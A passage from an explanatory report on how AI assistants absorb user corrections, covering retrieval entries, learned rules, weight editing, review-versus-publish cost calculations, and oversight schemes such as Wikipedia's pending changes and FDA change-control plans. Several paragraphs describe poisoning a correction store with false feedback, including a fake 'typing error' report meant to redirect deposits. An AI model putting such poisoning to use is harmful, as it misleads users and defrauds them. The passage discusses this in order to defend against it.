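To check for unwanted retrieval, the team asked 1,400 random customer questions. The search retrieved a new entry for 20 of them, and the team found that all 20 were about the topic of the correction. With no irrelevant retrievals in 1,400 questions, the true rate for random customer questions is probably below about 0.2%. But few random questions come close to the edge of an entry's scope, so this test could miss errors there. A random sample of the association's questions might cover bins and parking, for example, but not include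 the risky question about the hall on a Tuesday.

The team also ran a five-day test on live users, hiding the entries from a random 20% and comparing the change in that group's positive ratings with the change among everyone else. Hiding the entries reduced the chance of a thumbs-up by 11.44% (p = 0.055). This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the entries had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance in about one in 18 such experiments.

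None of these tests measures whether the corrections were true. The judge compared each answer with the user's correction because there was no independent right answer. If the user had been wrong about who can reset passwords, an assistant that repeated the mistake would have scored well. Users can also be pleased with a wrong answer, at least until they act on it.

In *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied whether the corrections were true. Their system stores the old question, a corrected answer and supporting evidence. It scores each stored item by how similar the old question and the evidence are to a new question, weighting the two equally. On three sets of general-knowledge questions, expert corrections raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.3. A comparable system that retrained the model on the corrections improved its score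 from 52.5 to 57.3 and took longer to change its answers, a delay the researchers call correction lag.

A system that is good at using corrections will also use false ones. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one in some of the corrections. With a quarter of them wrong, scores fell by less than three points on each set of questions. With three quarters wrong, two of the three scores were lower than before the experts had corrected anything, and one had dropped from 44.8 to 32.5.

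### When a correction becomes a rule

The entry about the hall corrects one fact. A system can also generalise from several corrections and store a rule that applies to cases nobody has corrected.

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a table of 159 cancer trial records. Many questions required information that the table doesn't contain but a reader can work out. For example, the table may list the drug nivolumab but not the protein it blocks, PD-1. The system selects the relevant trials with a database query, then derives the missing value for each one with a short program or a language model.

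The researchers supplied correct answers to 299 questions in place of expert corrections. The system turned them into 24 rules, each a program, and stored 72 approved queries. If the corrections behind a rule contained at least six distinct values, the system set aside 30% of those values and accepted the rule only if it reproduced at least 90% of the values set aside and at least 90% of the rest. On 1,201 questions the system hadn't learned from, the share of correct derived values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%.

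Part of that gain could have come from remembering answers about the same trials, so the researchers repeated the experiment using corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. A stored fact about one trial couldn't have improved answers about the others, but a rule for reading dosing schedules works for every trial that describes its schedule in a similar way, including trials added later.

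Applying a correction broadly can also do harm. The system applied a rule it had learned for one kind of question to 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels. Its score on those questions fell from 100% before the corrections to 5.9% afterwards. The overall average still rose because these were only 17 of 1,201 questions, so an operator who checked only the average would have missed the drop.

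The researchers sensibly conclude that experts should have to approve learned rules. But an expert who saw only the questions for which this rule works could approve it, so the reviewer also needs examples from similar kinds of questions. The study shows how far correct feedback can spread. It provides no evidence about mistaken feedback, because every correction came from the reference answers and no clinician used the system.

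If the association stores a rule such as "When the minutes and the house rules disagree, use the minutes," the secretary should limit it to decisions within the committee's power and to minutes that are newer than the house rules. The unrestricted rule would correct the closing time and perhaps the opening hours of the tennis court, but it would give the wrong answer if the house rules had changed after the meeting, or if the committee had decided something that only a vote of all members can change.

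### Applying a repair only when the new case supports it

A past correction may also contain several changes, only some of which fit a new case. *MIRA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from database queries. An old query was meant to count active customers who had placed an order. Its correction made three changes: it required an order, counted each customer only once and left out inactive customers. A new query should list every customer once, but some appear twice. It needs only the second change, and applying all three would wrongly remove customers who are inactive or haven't ordered.

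MIRA therefore divides old corrections into separate repairs. Each repair includes what the task must require for it to apply, what the mistake looks like and what to check in the database. When a new query arrives, MIRA searches for repairs that might be relevant. It uses one only if the new question requires it and the new query contains the same mistake. If either condition is still unclear, it can look up a fact in the database. It then adapts the repair to the new query and changes nothing else.

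The researchers tested MIRA on 1,785 queries, of which 1,130 were already correct. MIRA fixed 261 of the 655 wrong ones and broke 18 correct ones. A rival method that gave the model general guidelines drawn from past mistakes fixed almost as many, 247, but broke 80. In a smaller test with 371 queries, MIRA fixed 42 and broke 3. Without its check for evidence, it fixed almost as many, 40, but broke 14.

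In the hall example, the day, the date and the room determine whether the correction applies. If a member asks only "When does the hall close?", the assistant doesn't know whether to use the later time, so it should give both times or ask which day the member means.

When the researchers behind *COUNTERMEM* shuffled their tested corrections among other tasks, one agent's gain of 18.5 points became a loss of 1.1.

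Approval can make misuse more likely if the assistant treats it as permission to apply an old choice everywhere. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, gave an agent notes from an earlier task that someone had corrected and accepted. In one case, the new task was a company valuation that explicitly required mid-year discounting, which treats each year's money as arriving halfway through the year. The notes described a full-year method as approved by the user. The agent calculated both versions but chose the full-year result. It had done the task correctly without any notes.

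In one of the three experiments, the average hid such effects completely. The agent succeeded on 45 of 100 tasks whether it had notes from the failed attempt or the corrected one, but the corrected notes turned ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures. With no notes, it succeeded on 47. An operator should therefore check individual answers as well as the total, and compare them with the assistant's results without an entry.

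Programming agents misuse their memories in similar ways. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. Across five memory systems, it found 115 failures in which a stored note had visibly shaped the wrong decision. For example, agents applied an old solution to the wrong component or extended it beyond what the task needed. They tended to treat the note as the solution instead of checking it against the new task.

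### What editing the weights does to other answers

An entry can affect an answer only if the search retrieves it. But edited weights can influence every answer the model gives, so a change meant for one fact can affect unrelated ones.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on three models, all now old. A single edit had only minor side effects. After 1,000 edits in a row, the models kept the expected answers to unrelated questions only 21.3% of the time on average. Without one method, GRACE, that average would be about 4%. GRACE, which keeps its edits outside the original weights, left all the unrelated answers intact but corrected only about 2% of the answers it was supposed to change.

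Newer methods do better on general tests. With *FisherEdit* (2026), a model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. Its scores also stayed stable on six tests of skills such as programming and science. But neither measure covers how well a model judges the documents it retrieves, where *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability* (Anand, 2026) found hidden damage.

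Anand also tested edited models with a working search. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The original model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, which fell to 47.1% after 1,000 edits with the gentlest method. Real searches rarely return such a difficult mixture, so the loss in ordinary use would probably be smaller. The weakness still matters for an assistant that may see both the house rules and the minutes.

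Standard tests of editing can miss severe damage. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, the model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell to the level of guessing after 1,000 edits. The model still gave the edited facts correctly every time, and the usual check on neighbouring facts looked normal.

An edited model can also give the new answer to a similar prompt that needs a different one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux was English. The models also tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". In one set of such facts, a common editing method produced the new answer for 95.5% of normal openings and 87.0% of negated ones. In another set, the figures were 77.5% and 6.2%, so the problem depends heavily on the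 kind of fact. An association that edited its model to say "23:00" would at least need to check whether "When does the hall not close at 23:00?" still gets a sensible answer.

Edits to a model's weights may also be lost when developers train the model further on other material. In the worst case reported in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), the success rate of the edits fell from 93.23% to 50.45%. An operator who has edited the weights therefore has to retest the corrections after every later round of training.

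Stored entries have side effects too. In the Mosaic AI test, the judge found that 11.6% of answers with rewritten entries had lost important correct content from the original answer, although some of this loss may be ordinary variation. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for edited weights, because the models, questions and numbers of corrections differ. But the operator can at least see which answers a separate entry was used for.

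### Testing one entry

Before relying on the entry, the secretary can test it with a short list of questions. The right result for each should come from the minutes, the house rules or another record.

| Kind of question | Example | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | When does the hall close on Saturday? | 23:00 |
| A paraphrase | How late can our party in the hall go on 28 November? | 23:00, because the 28th is a Saturday |
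| A near miss on the day | When does the hall close on Tuesday? | 22:00 |
| A near miss on the date | When did the hall close on Saturday 24 October? | 22:00 |
| A near miss on the place | When does the side room close on Saturday? | The side room's own closing time, or an admission that the assistant doesn't know it |
| An unrelated question | When do the bins go out? | The same answer as before |

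She should ask each question with and without the entry, and note whether the search retrieved the entry and what the assistant answered. It doesn't matter if the search retrieves the entry for the Tuesday question, as long as the assistant answers 22:00. If it answers 23:00 to the Saturday question without the entry, it may have found the minutes, and the entry may be unnecessary.

Near misses should get the most questions, because they test the limits of the scope. Even if the assistant gets ten out of ten right, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as about 26%. The secretary should also set a few questions aside while she improves the entry's wording. Otherwise the entry may work for the questions on her list but fail for everyone else's.

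The fix depends on how the test failed. If the search misses the entry, she can add the words members use, such as "party" or "how late". If the search retrieves the entry but the assistant still answers 22:00, she should look for a conflicting text in the same context, probably the house rules.

If the assistant gives 23:00 for Tuesday, it has applied a true fact to the wrong day, and the secretary should leave the fact unchanged. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for teams of agents that distinguishes between a faulty rule and a misapplied one. The system runs a task once with a single stored rule and once with no memory. If the rule made the result worse in a case outside its scope, the system can add a condition for when to avoid it. It rewrites the rule only if the harm occurred within the scope and the record of the run shows a specific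 defect. It then tests the rewritten rule on earlier tasks, including some where the old version had helped. For the secretary, that means making the days in the entry more prominent, then asking the Saturday question again to check that the answer is still correct.

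## Why low-risk and reversible changes are treated differently

The assistant keeps giving the old answer while the secretary checks a correction and tests its entry. For some corrections, this delay does more harm than an occasional mistake would, so an organisation can reasonably publish them at once and check them later.

Whether that is wise depends on both risk and reversibility. The risk of a change depends on how likely it is to be false and how much harm it would do if it were. A change is reversible if someone can undo its effects, and not only its text, at acceptable cost. The association could receive corrections with any combination of the two:

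| Risk | Reversible? | Proposed correction | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | The caretaker's extension is 12, not 21 | A member reaches the wrong person and dials again |
| Low | No | The group photo at the picnic is at 15:00, not 14:00 | A few members miss the photo |
| High | Yes | The monthly service charge is €140, not €120 | Many households pay too much, and the treasurer refunds them |
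| High | No | Subtenants can't apply for a hardship grant | A family that qualifies doesn't apply and misses the deadline |

The secretary could delete any of these entries in seconds, and the assistant would go back to its earlier answer. But that wouldn't reopen applications for the grant, or recover a deposit that a member had already paid to a stranger because of a wrong account number.

A reversible change can become irreversible over time. If the secretary discovers the mistake about subtenants three weeks before the deadline, she can write to everyone who asked, and the family can still apply. If she discovers it a day after the deadline, she can apologise, but the family can no longer apply. Similarly, a €20 refund in March comes too late to help a household that went overdrawn in January.

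### A rule for reviewing first

To decide whether to review a correction before publishing it, the association can compare the expected costs of the two options. Let *p* be the chance that the correction is false. If the association publishes a false correction on arrival, *n* people a day get a wrong answer for the *D* days until someone notices, and each wrong answer does harm *h*. Deleting the entry leaves a further harm, *R*, that nobody can undo. The expected cost of publishing first is

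p(nDh + R).

Reviewing first costs *c* for the secretary's time. If the correction is true, the assistant also repeats the old error to *n* people a day for the *w* days that the correction waits, at a cost of *b* each time. The secretary misses a share *m* of false corrections, and those do the same harm as before. The expected cost of reviewing first is

c + (1 − p)nwb + pm(nDh + R).

Reviewing first is therefore cheaper when

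p(1 − m)(nDh + R) > c + (1 − p)nwb.

The left side is the harm that the review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the work and the delay. (In the earlier calculation of errors in the store, *b* was the share of false corrections that a reviewer accepts. Here that share is *m*.)

The table gives invented values, with costs in euros, for a correction to the hall's closing time and a correction to the rules for a hardship grant.

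| | Hall hours | Hardship grant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the correction is false (*p*) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of false corrections that the reviewer misses (*m*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Uses per day (*n*) | 5 | 5 |
| Days until someone notices an error (*D*) | 2 | 60 |
| Harm per wrong answer (*h*) | 1 | 50 |
| Harm that deletion can't undo (*R*) | 2 | 2,000 |
| Cost of the review (*c*) | 4 | 4 |
| Days of waiting (*w*) | 1 | 1 |
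| Cost of each repeat of the old error (*b*) | 1 | 50 |
| Harm prevented by review | 0.96 | 1,360 |
| Cost of review and delay | 8.50 | 229 |

For the hall, review prevents 0.1 × 0.8 × (5 × 2 × 1 + 2) = 0.96 in harm and costs 4 + 0.9 × 5 × 1 × 1 = 8.5, so the association should publish the correction before reviewing it. For the grant, review prevents 0.1 × 0.8 × (5 × 60 × 50 + 2,000) = 1,360 in harm and costs 4 + 0.9 × 5 × 1 × 50 = 229, so the correction should wait for review.

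Nobody knows *p* exactly, but a rough guess is enough in these two cases. Reviewing the hall correction first is worthwhile only if it has more than a 62% chance of being false, while a 2% chance is enough to justify reviewing the grant correction first.

The number of people who ask matters even less, because *n* appears on both sides. When more people ask, a false correction reaches more of them, but a delay also leaves more of them with the old error. The rule gives the same two results for five thousand questions a day as for five.

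Fast detection can matter as much as the ability to delete an entry. If someone would notice a mistake about the grant within two days instead of sixty, review would prevent only 200, less than its cost of 229, so the association should publish first. The break-even detection time is about three and a half days. But mistakes about the grant are hard to detect quickly, because people who hear that they can't apply have little reason to come back.

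The rule counts the whole of *R* as soon as a false entry goes live, which is right if the deadline is tomorrow. If the deadline is two months away, the harm builds up more slowly. If *R* grew evenly to 2,000 over the 60 days, it would be only about 67 after two days, and the harm prevented by review would fall from 200 to about 45.

A wrong closing time isn't always harmless either. If a false entry would irreversibly cost members more than about €96 on average, that correction should wait too. They could easily lose that much if a band arrives when the hall is shut. A correction that moves the closing time later therefore deserves more caution than one that moves it earlier.

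Publishing first also works better when the entry is narrow. If the association had published the member's correction as soon as it arrived, an entry covering only Saturday, the day the question was about, would have stayed true.

The association also has an option that the rule leaves out: the assistant can stop giving the old answer and refer people to the secretary while she checks the grant correction. If each referral costs €5 in inconvenience, a day's wait costs €25 instead of €225. Review then costs €29 in total, well below the €200 loss it would prevent even if an error would be detected in two days. On serious matters, saying that it doesn't know yet will often be better than giving either answer.

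### Vigil

*Help Without Being Asked* describes Vigil, a ByteDance support system that saves and uses new information on a large scale without requiring anyone to approve it first. Vigil joins conversations between customers and human support analysts on the company's cloud platform. If it can't answer a question and the analyst does, it saves the analyst's answer. It also saves its own answers when someone clicks "Accept", and material from documents shared in the conversation.

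A model reviews the stored material only later, when nobody has accepted an answer based on it, and then keeps, updates or deletes it. Between March 2025 and January 2026, Vigil took part in 131,433 support conversations, saved 272,325 entries and gave 136,234 answers.

An incident in June 2025 shows the advantage of not waiting for approval. A host machine failed, and the system that should have automatically moved customers' services elsewhere didn't work. An analyst told the first affected customer to move the service by hand to a reserved machine. Later that day another customer reported the same problem, and Vigil suggested the workaround before an analyst stepped in. The engineers expected to have a permanent fix within a day, so a one-day wait would have made the stored workaround nearly useless.

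A case from the following month shows the disadvantage. A customer couldn't upload a file, and encoding the file's name differently fixed the problem. Vigil saved this fix and suggested it to the next customer with the same error message. But that customer's problem came from a bug in one version of a software kit. The review identified the difference and added the missing conditions to the entry, but only after the customer had received the wrong advice.

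The developers tested Vigil on 300 sampled support conversations, with a language model judging whether each answer was correct. With the model used in the live system, 15.4% of answers were correct without any stored knowledge. Learning from conversations raised this to 40.9%, and reviewing the entries after use raised it to 59.1%. This review improved accuracy for all seven models tested, by 2.4 to 18.2 percentage points.

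These results support checking entries after publication, but they don't show that this is better than checking them before, because no version of Vigil in the test required prior approval. The developers also don't report how many entries are false, how long the false ones stay in use or what happened to customers who followed them. Without that information, nobody can work out *p*, *D* or *R* for Vigil.

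False entries could last. The system reviews an entry only after using it, and it had saved twice as many entries as it had given answers, so many may never have been reviewed. Vigil also has no button for reporting a wrong answer. The developers left it out because people click such buttons for very different reasons, from factual errors to broken links. This does make the clicks hard to interpret, but leaving out the button removes one way of finding mistakes quickly.

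Vigil's setting makes publishing before review safer than elsewhere. An analyst is in the conversation and can contradict a bad answer, and each answer appears on a card that marks it as AI-generated and links to its sources. A resident who asks about a hardship grant late at night has no analyst to correct a bad answer.

### One switch for every correction

BigPanda makes software for handling IT incidents. Its *Knowledge Corrections (IA)* explains that the company's assistant turns user feedback into corrections, each of which is pending, approved or rejected. A customer's administrator can review the corrections or switch on automatic approval for all of them.

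The software sorts corrections into three types: a user's style preference, a factual error, and a "routing" error, where the assistant should have followed a different plan. A style preference affects only the user who gave it, so approving it automatically can do little harm, whereas a false fact could mislead a whole team during an outage. The software could therefore approve style preferences at once and hold back the rest, but the help page describes only one switch for all three types.

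Administrators can still fix mistakes afterwards, and BigPanda's *Learned Knowledge (IA)* describes how to change what the assistant has learned from incorrect feedback. But if an administrator turns on automatic approval and nobody looks at that page, the later check never happens.

### Wikipedia's pending changes

Wikipedia has combined both approaches for years. On most pages of the English edition, anyone's edit appears immediately, and other editors remove bad ones afterwards. A small number of pages have a setting called pending changes. According to Wikipedia's help page on the setting, readers who aren't logged in don't see an edit by a new or unregistered user until a reviewer has accepted it. Any later edits also stay hidden from them until then, even if an experienced editor made them. That would be a nuisance on a busy page, which may be why Wikipedia recommends the setting for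 pages that people seldom edit but often vandalise.

The contributors who planned pending changes wanted to keep its use narrow. Wikipedia's essay on pending changes caveats lists the agreed uses as blatant vandalism, copyright violations, breaches of the policy on living people, and relatively low-profile pages. False claims about living people fit the rule well because removing an accusation, even within minutes, doesn't repair the person's reputation among those who have already read it.

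The reviews are quick. Wikipedia's guidelines on reviewing pending changes describe them as a check for vandalism and other obviously inappropriate content. This keeps *c* low and the queue short (no pages were waiting on 19 February 2026), but reviewers who look only for obvious problems will probably miss many believable errors, such as a birth year off by one.

Other language editions have used a similar system, FlaggedRevs, on a much larger scale. It lets trusted editors publish directly and holds back everyone else's edits. On the German Wikipedia, a registered editor becomes trusted after at least 300 edits and 30 comments. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) compared 17 editions in the year before and the year after each adopted the system.

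The number of rejected edits visible to readers fell sharply, by 1.27 standard deviations (a measure of how much the monthly figures normally vary). This largely follows from the design, because readers never see an edit that a reviewer rejects while it is hidden. The side effects are more informative. Edits by people without accounts fell by about 0.63 standard deviations, and newcomers became very slightly less likely to return. The researchers found no clear drop in edits overall and little sign that people had become more careful, but their method could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

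The drop in edits by people without accounts has a reported *p*-value of 0.003, which meets the researchers' stricter statistical threshold of 0.00625, although they say it doesn't. The loss of casual contributors therefore deserves more weight than their summary gives it, particularly for an organisation that depends on occasional users to report mistakes.

The median wait for review of edits by people without accounts was two hours on the German Wikipedia, which had 19,994 reviewers, and more than 13 days on the Russian one, which had 2,422. A difference this large can reverse the decision about the grant. With a 13-day wait, the cost of reviewing first rises from 229 to 2,929, which is more than the 1,360 it prevents. With a two-hour wait, the cost falls to about 23, and reviewing first is worthwhile even if someone would notice a mistake within two days. An association with a 13-day queue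 should find a second reviewer or use a holding answer, because publishing unchecked grant rules would still put families at risk.

### Approving a kind of change in advance

Medical regulators face a similar problem, since an update can improve a device or harm its users. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, if the FDA authorises it, make the changes the plan covers without applying again. The FDA notes that this option is now part of the law.

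Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan for an AI-enabled device should describe each planned change, explain how the manufacturer will test and introduce it, and assess the benefits and risks. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. If a change fails its test because of a problem the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out. For automatic updates, the agency suggests setting boundaries on what the software may alter.

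The association's committee could, in the same way, approve a kind of correction once instead of reviewing every case. For example, it might let the assistant use a new closing time for the hall before the secretary has checked it, provided that the time is between 20:00 and 23:00 and the entry covers only the day in question. A correction to midnight would still have to wait for the secretary's check.

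The FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025. It is a set of recommendations, and experience with it is still limited. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a study covering 2023 to 2025 found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices weren't using these plans.

The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, the kind of model behind chat assistants, and published a discussion paper for comment in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a reply from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports the paper's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Independence matters for the association too, because a member who reads a wrong service charge may notice that it looks too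 high, but loses that chance if the assistant collects the money itself.

The European Union's AI Act only partly addresses systems that learn from the consequences of their own mistakes, through a rule on feedback loops. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* text requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later input. The association could create such a loop if somebody copied the assistant's wrong closing time into the welcome leaflet and added the leaflet to the assistant's documents.

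The paragraph doesn't require a person to approve every change. The Act also relies on monitoring after release. The recital quoted by the AI Act Explorer describes this monitoring as a way to deal with the risks of learning systems more quickly. In the rule above, monitoring shortens *D*.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). An assistant that answers questions about a community hall is very unlikely to count as high-risk. The paragraph also doesn't specify whether an assistant "continues to learn" if its correction store grows while its weights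 stay the same.

### When the low-risk label is wrong

Treating low-risk changes differently works only if someone can identify them. With the figures above, publishing a hall correction before review saves 8.5 − 0.96 = 7.54, while publishing a grant correction before review loses 1,360 − 229 = 1,131. One grant correction published before review by mistake therefore cancels the savings from 150 hall corrections.

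It is easy to misjudge a correction as low-risk, because the same fact can be low-risk for most of the year and high-risk for one afternoon. Consider the correction "The office closes at 16:00 on Fridays, not 17:00." If the office accepts grant applications until closing time and the deadline is a Friday, an error in either direction could matter a great deal. For example, if the office really closes at 16:00 but the stored entry gives 17:00, a family that arrives at 16:30 loses the grant.

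People can also exploit the labels. Someone who wants to steal deposits could report a "typing error" in the association's account number and ask to change two digits. The request would get through if software measured risk by the size of an edit, or if contributors could mark their own corrections as minor.

Relying on trusted contributors has a similar weakness. A patient vandal could make 300 harmless edits to the German Wikipedia before making a harmful one, and someone who steals the caretaker's password gets the caretaker's privileges. Trust is still useful evidence about *p*, but it doesn't reduce *R*, so the association should check a new account number even if the treasurer sends it.

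The safest approach is to list the facts that may skip review and hold back everything else. The committee should choose those facts according to what members do with them, because even a short, plausible correction can lead members to move money. Software can move a doubtful correction to stricter treatment, but only a person should be able to move one to looser treatment. This will delay some harmless corrections, but each delay costs €7.54, so the association can afford many of them to avoid one mistake about a grant.

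### Small changes that add up

Limiting the size of each change doesn't limit the total change. Suppose the assistant may move a closing time by up to 15 minutes without review. Four such changes can turn 22:00 into 23:00, although a single one-hour change would need review. For this reason, the FDA recommends that manufacturers compare a modified device with the original as well as with the last version. The association can similarly measure every change from the last closing time the secretary approved.

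Two entries can also cause an error together that neither causes alone. One might state that members call the side room "the small hall", and another that "the halls close at 23:00 on Saturdays". The assistant could then wrongly conclude that the side room closes at 23:00 on Saturdays. Testing each entry separately would miss this error. For this reason, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how planned changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

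Even unrelated mistakes can build up. If a tenth of unreviewed corrections are false, 200 of them in a year would include about 20 false ones. A member who has found three wrong phone extensions may reasonably stop believing the assistant about the defibrillator. The association can reduce this risk by limiting how many unreviewed entries are live at once. With a limit of 20, about two would be false at any time.

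### The harm done by waiting

Reviewing every correction before publishing it also lengthens the queue. Suppose twelve corrections reach the secretary each week, and three are harmless enough to publish before review. If she later spot-checks one of those three, she has ten checks to do instead of twelve. She can manage ten a week, so the queue stops growing. This helps the serious corrections most, because they no longer wait behind minor ones such as changes to phone extensions.

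Adding up the harms to different people shouldn't settle every case, however, because with enough users, many small annoyances could outweigh one family's lost grant. The family could fairly object to that. The secretary also saves time when a correction skips review, while someone else bears the loss if the correction is false. An organisation can protect people in that position by always reviewing a correction before it is used if a mistake could cause someone an irreversible loss above a set limit.

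### A workable set of tiers

The association can calculate the nine numbers once, to assign each topic to one of four tiers, so it doesn't need to calculate them for every message.

| Tier | Example | Before the change goes live | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | "Show me times as 11 pm, not 23:00" | Nothing; it affects only this member | The member can change it at any time |
| Publish first | A phone extension, or a closing time for the hall between 20:00 and 23:00 | Software checks the topic and the limits, and keeps the entry as narrow as the question | The secretary checks it within two days; an unchecked entry expires after seven |
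| Review first | Anything that isn't on the list for another tier | The secretary checks a record, and the assistant mentions that its current answer is in doubt | She rechecks a sample |
| Two reviewers | Grants, payments, safety and legal deadlines | Two people check separately, and the assistant refers questions to the secretary | Someone rechecks it before each deadline |

Entries in the publish-first tier still need a review. The review takes the secretary the same time before or after publication, so *c* no longer affects the choice. If she would check the hall correction after a day in either case, reviewing it before publication prevents harm of 0.1 × 0.8 × (5 × 1 × 1 + 2) = 0.56, but the delay causes a loss of 4.5, so publishing first is still clearly better.

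The expiry date protects members if she forgets to check a published correction, which could otherwise easily stay in use without review. If an entry expires unchecked, the correction should move to the review-first tier, so that a true one isn't lost and the assistant doesn't go back to answering 22:00 with full confidence.

Before a review, letting the assistant express doubt is usually safer than letting it state a new fact, but people can abuse this too. A neighbour who dislikes parties could keep disputing the correct closing time to make it always appear uncertain. Once the secretary has checked the time, the same objection shouldn't reopen the question unless it comes with new evidence.

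Her later checks also show whether a topic is in the right tier. If 5 of the first 20 corrections about the hall turn out to be false, the best estimate of *p* is 25% instead of 10%. That is still below the 62% at which reviewing them first would be worthwhile, but a topic with more at stake might have to move up a tier. Some topics should change tiers depending on the date. For example, in the last weeks before a grant deadline, the office's Friday closing time belongs in the same tier as the grant.

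## How a wrong correction can persist unnoticed

Suppose a member writes in late November that the side room also closes at 23:00 on Saturdays. The secretary opens the minutes of 14 October, sees "23:00" and "Saturdays", and approves the correction. But the committee's decision covered only the community hall, and the side room still closes at 21:00. The secretary has published a false entry that cites a real record as its source.

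A wrong correction persists if it keeps causing wrong answers after someone has published it. This can happen through reuse, copying or regeneration, and deleting the entry fixes more of the problem in some of these cases than in others.

| Form | Example | After the secretary deletes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The assistant retrieves the entry whenever someone asks about the side room | The wrong answers stop |
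| Copying | A volunteer asks the assistant for the hours and prints 23:00 in the welcome leaflet | The leaflet, a descendant of the entry, still has 23:00 |
| Regeneration | Members book the side room until 23:00, and the assistant later works out the room's hours from the bookings | The bookings are still there, and the assistant can arrive at 23:00 again |

Regeneration is the hardest to trace because the error doesn't have to be written down anywhere. None of the bookings says "the side room closes at 23:00", so a search for that sentence would find nothing.

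### Why approval makes an error harder to see

Before the secretary published the entry, the assistant replied that it didn't have the side room's hours. Now it answers 23:00 and cites an entry with the secretary's approval and a reference to the minutes. A member who remembers 21:00 will probably assume that the hours have changed. An automatic check that compares each answer with its source would pass this one because it matches the entry.

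The secretary has good reason to trust the entry too. If 5% of published entries are wrong, the odds that this one is wrong are 1 to 19. With the likelihood ratio of 3 used earlier, one flag raises the odds to 3 to 19, or 14%, so she could reasonably conclude that the member is mistaken. The entry would be more likely wrong than right only after three independent flags (27 to 19, or 59%).

She doesn't have to wait for three flags, because rereading the item in the minutes is quick. But she has to open the minutes again, because the note "checked against the minutes of 14 October" shows only that she looked at them once. The note would be the same if she had misread them.

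Wikipedia's editors awarded "good article" status to a page about an invented "Bicholim conflict", and the page kept that status for about five years until someone exposed the hoax in 2012. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) mention the case in *Disinformation on the Web*, a study of Wikipedia hoaxes.

A respected source can protect a claim in the same way. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 Wikipedia citations of papers that journals had formally withdrawn because of errors, misconduct or other serious problems. In 51.5% of cases, the citation was already there when the journal withdrew the paper. In another 20.1%, an editor added it afterwards without a warning. These citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before someone removed them or warned readers in the text.

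Editors took longer to correct citations of retracted papers that other scientists had cited many times. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may find it hard to challenge a source that seems authoritative. This is only an association, and highly cited papers may differ from others in other ways. A retracted paper can also contain true statements, so the study measures how long unreliable sources stay in place, which only approximates how long false claims do. Editors corrected citations sooner when a program called RetractionBot had marked them, which suggests that many had stayed because nobody had noticed the retraction.

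### How long it takes until someone reports an error

Suppose members report 2% of wrong answers. (The earlier calculation with flags used 3%, but an answer that cites an approved entry probably draws fewer objections.) If every wrong answer has the same independent chance *r* of a report, the average number of wrong answers up to and including the first reported one is

1/*r* = 1/0.02 = 50.

If members ask the question *q* times a day, the average wait is 1/(*rq*) days.

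| How often members ask | Average wait for the first report |
|---|---|
| Five times a day | 10 days |
| Once a day | 50 days |
| Once every five days | 250 days |
| Once a month | About 4 years |

In every row of the table, an average of 50 people get a wrong answer before the first report. But an error about a rarely asked question lasts much longer, which gives people more time to copy it. If members ask about the side room once every five days, a monthly newsletter could repeat the wrong time eight times before anyone reports it. If the secretary waits for three reports before she acts, the averages rise to 150 wrong answers and 750 days.

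These are averages, and some errors can last much longer. The chance that nobody has reported an error after *n* wrong answers is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is 36% after 50 answers and 13% after 100.

The reporting rate also depends on whether people find out that the answer was wrong. A family will notice if they have to leave the side room at 21:00 in the middle of a party, but a family wrongly told that subtenants can't apply for a hardship grant may never find out. If members report only one in a thousand such answers and the question comes up every five days, the first report would take nearly 14 years on average. A lack of reports is therefore poor evidence that an entry is right when few people have used it, or when those people had no way to discover a mistake.

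### What happened to hoaxes on Wikipedia

Wikipedia hoaxes show how long errors can last in a reference work that people check. Kumar and colleagues studied 21,218 hoax articles, each about something invented or grossly misrepresented, that editors eventually flagged and deleted. Trusted volunteers review nearly all new articles within a day. They or others flagged 90% of these hoaxes within an hour of that first review, 92% within a day, and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year.

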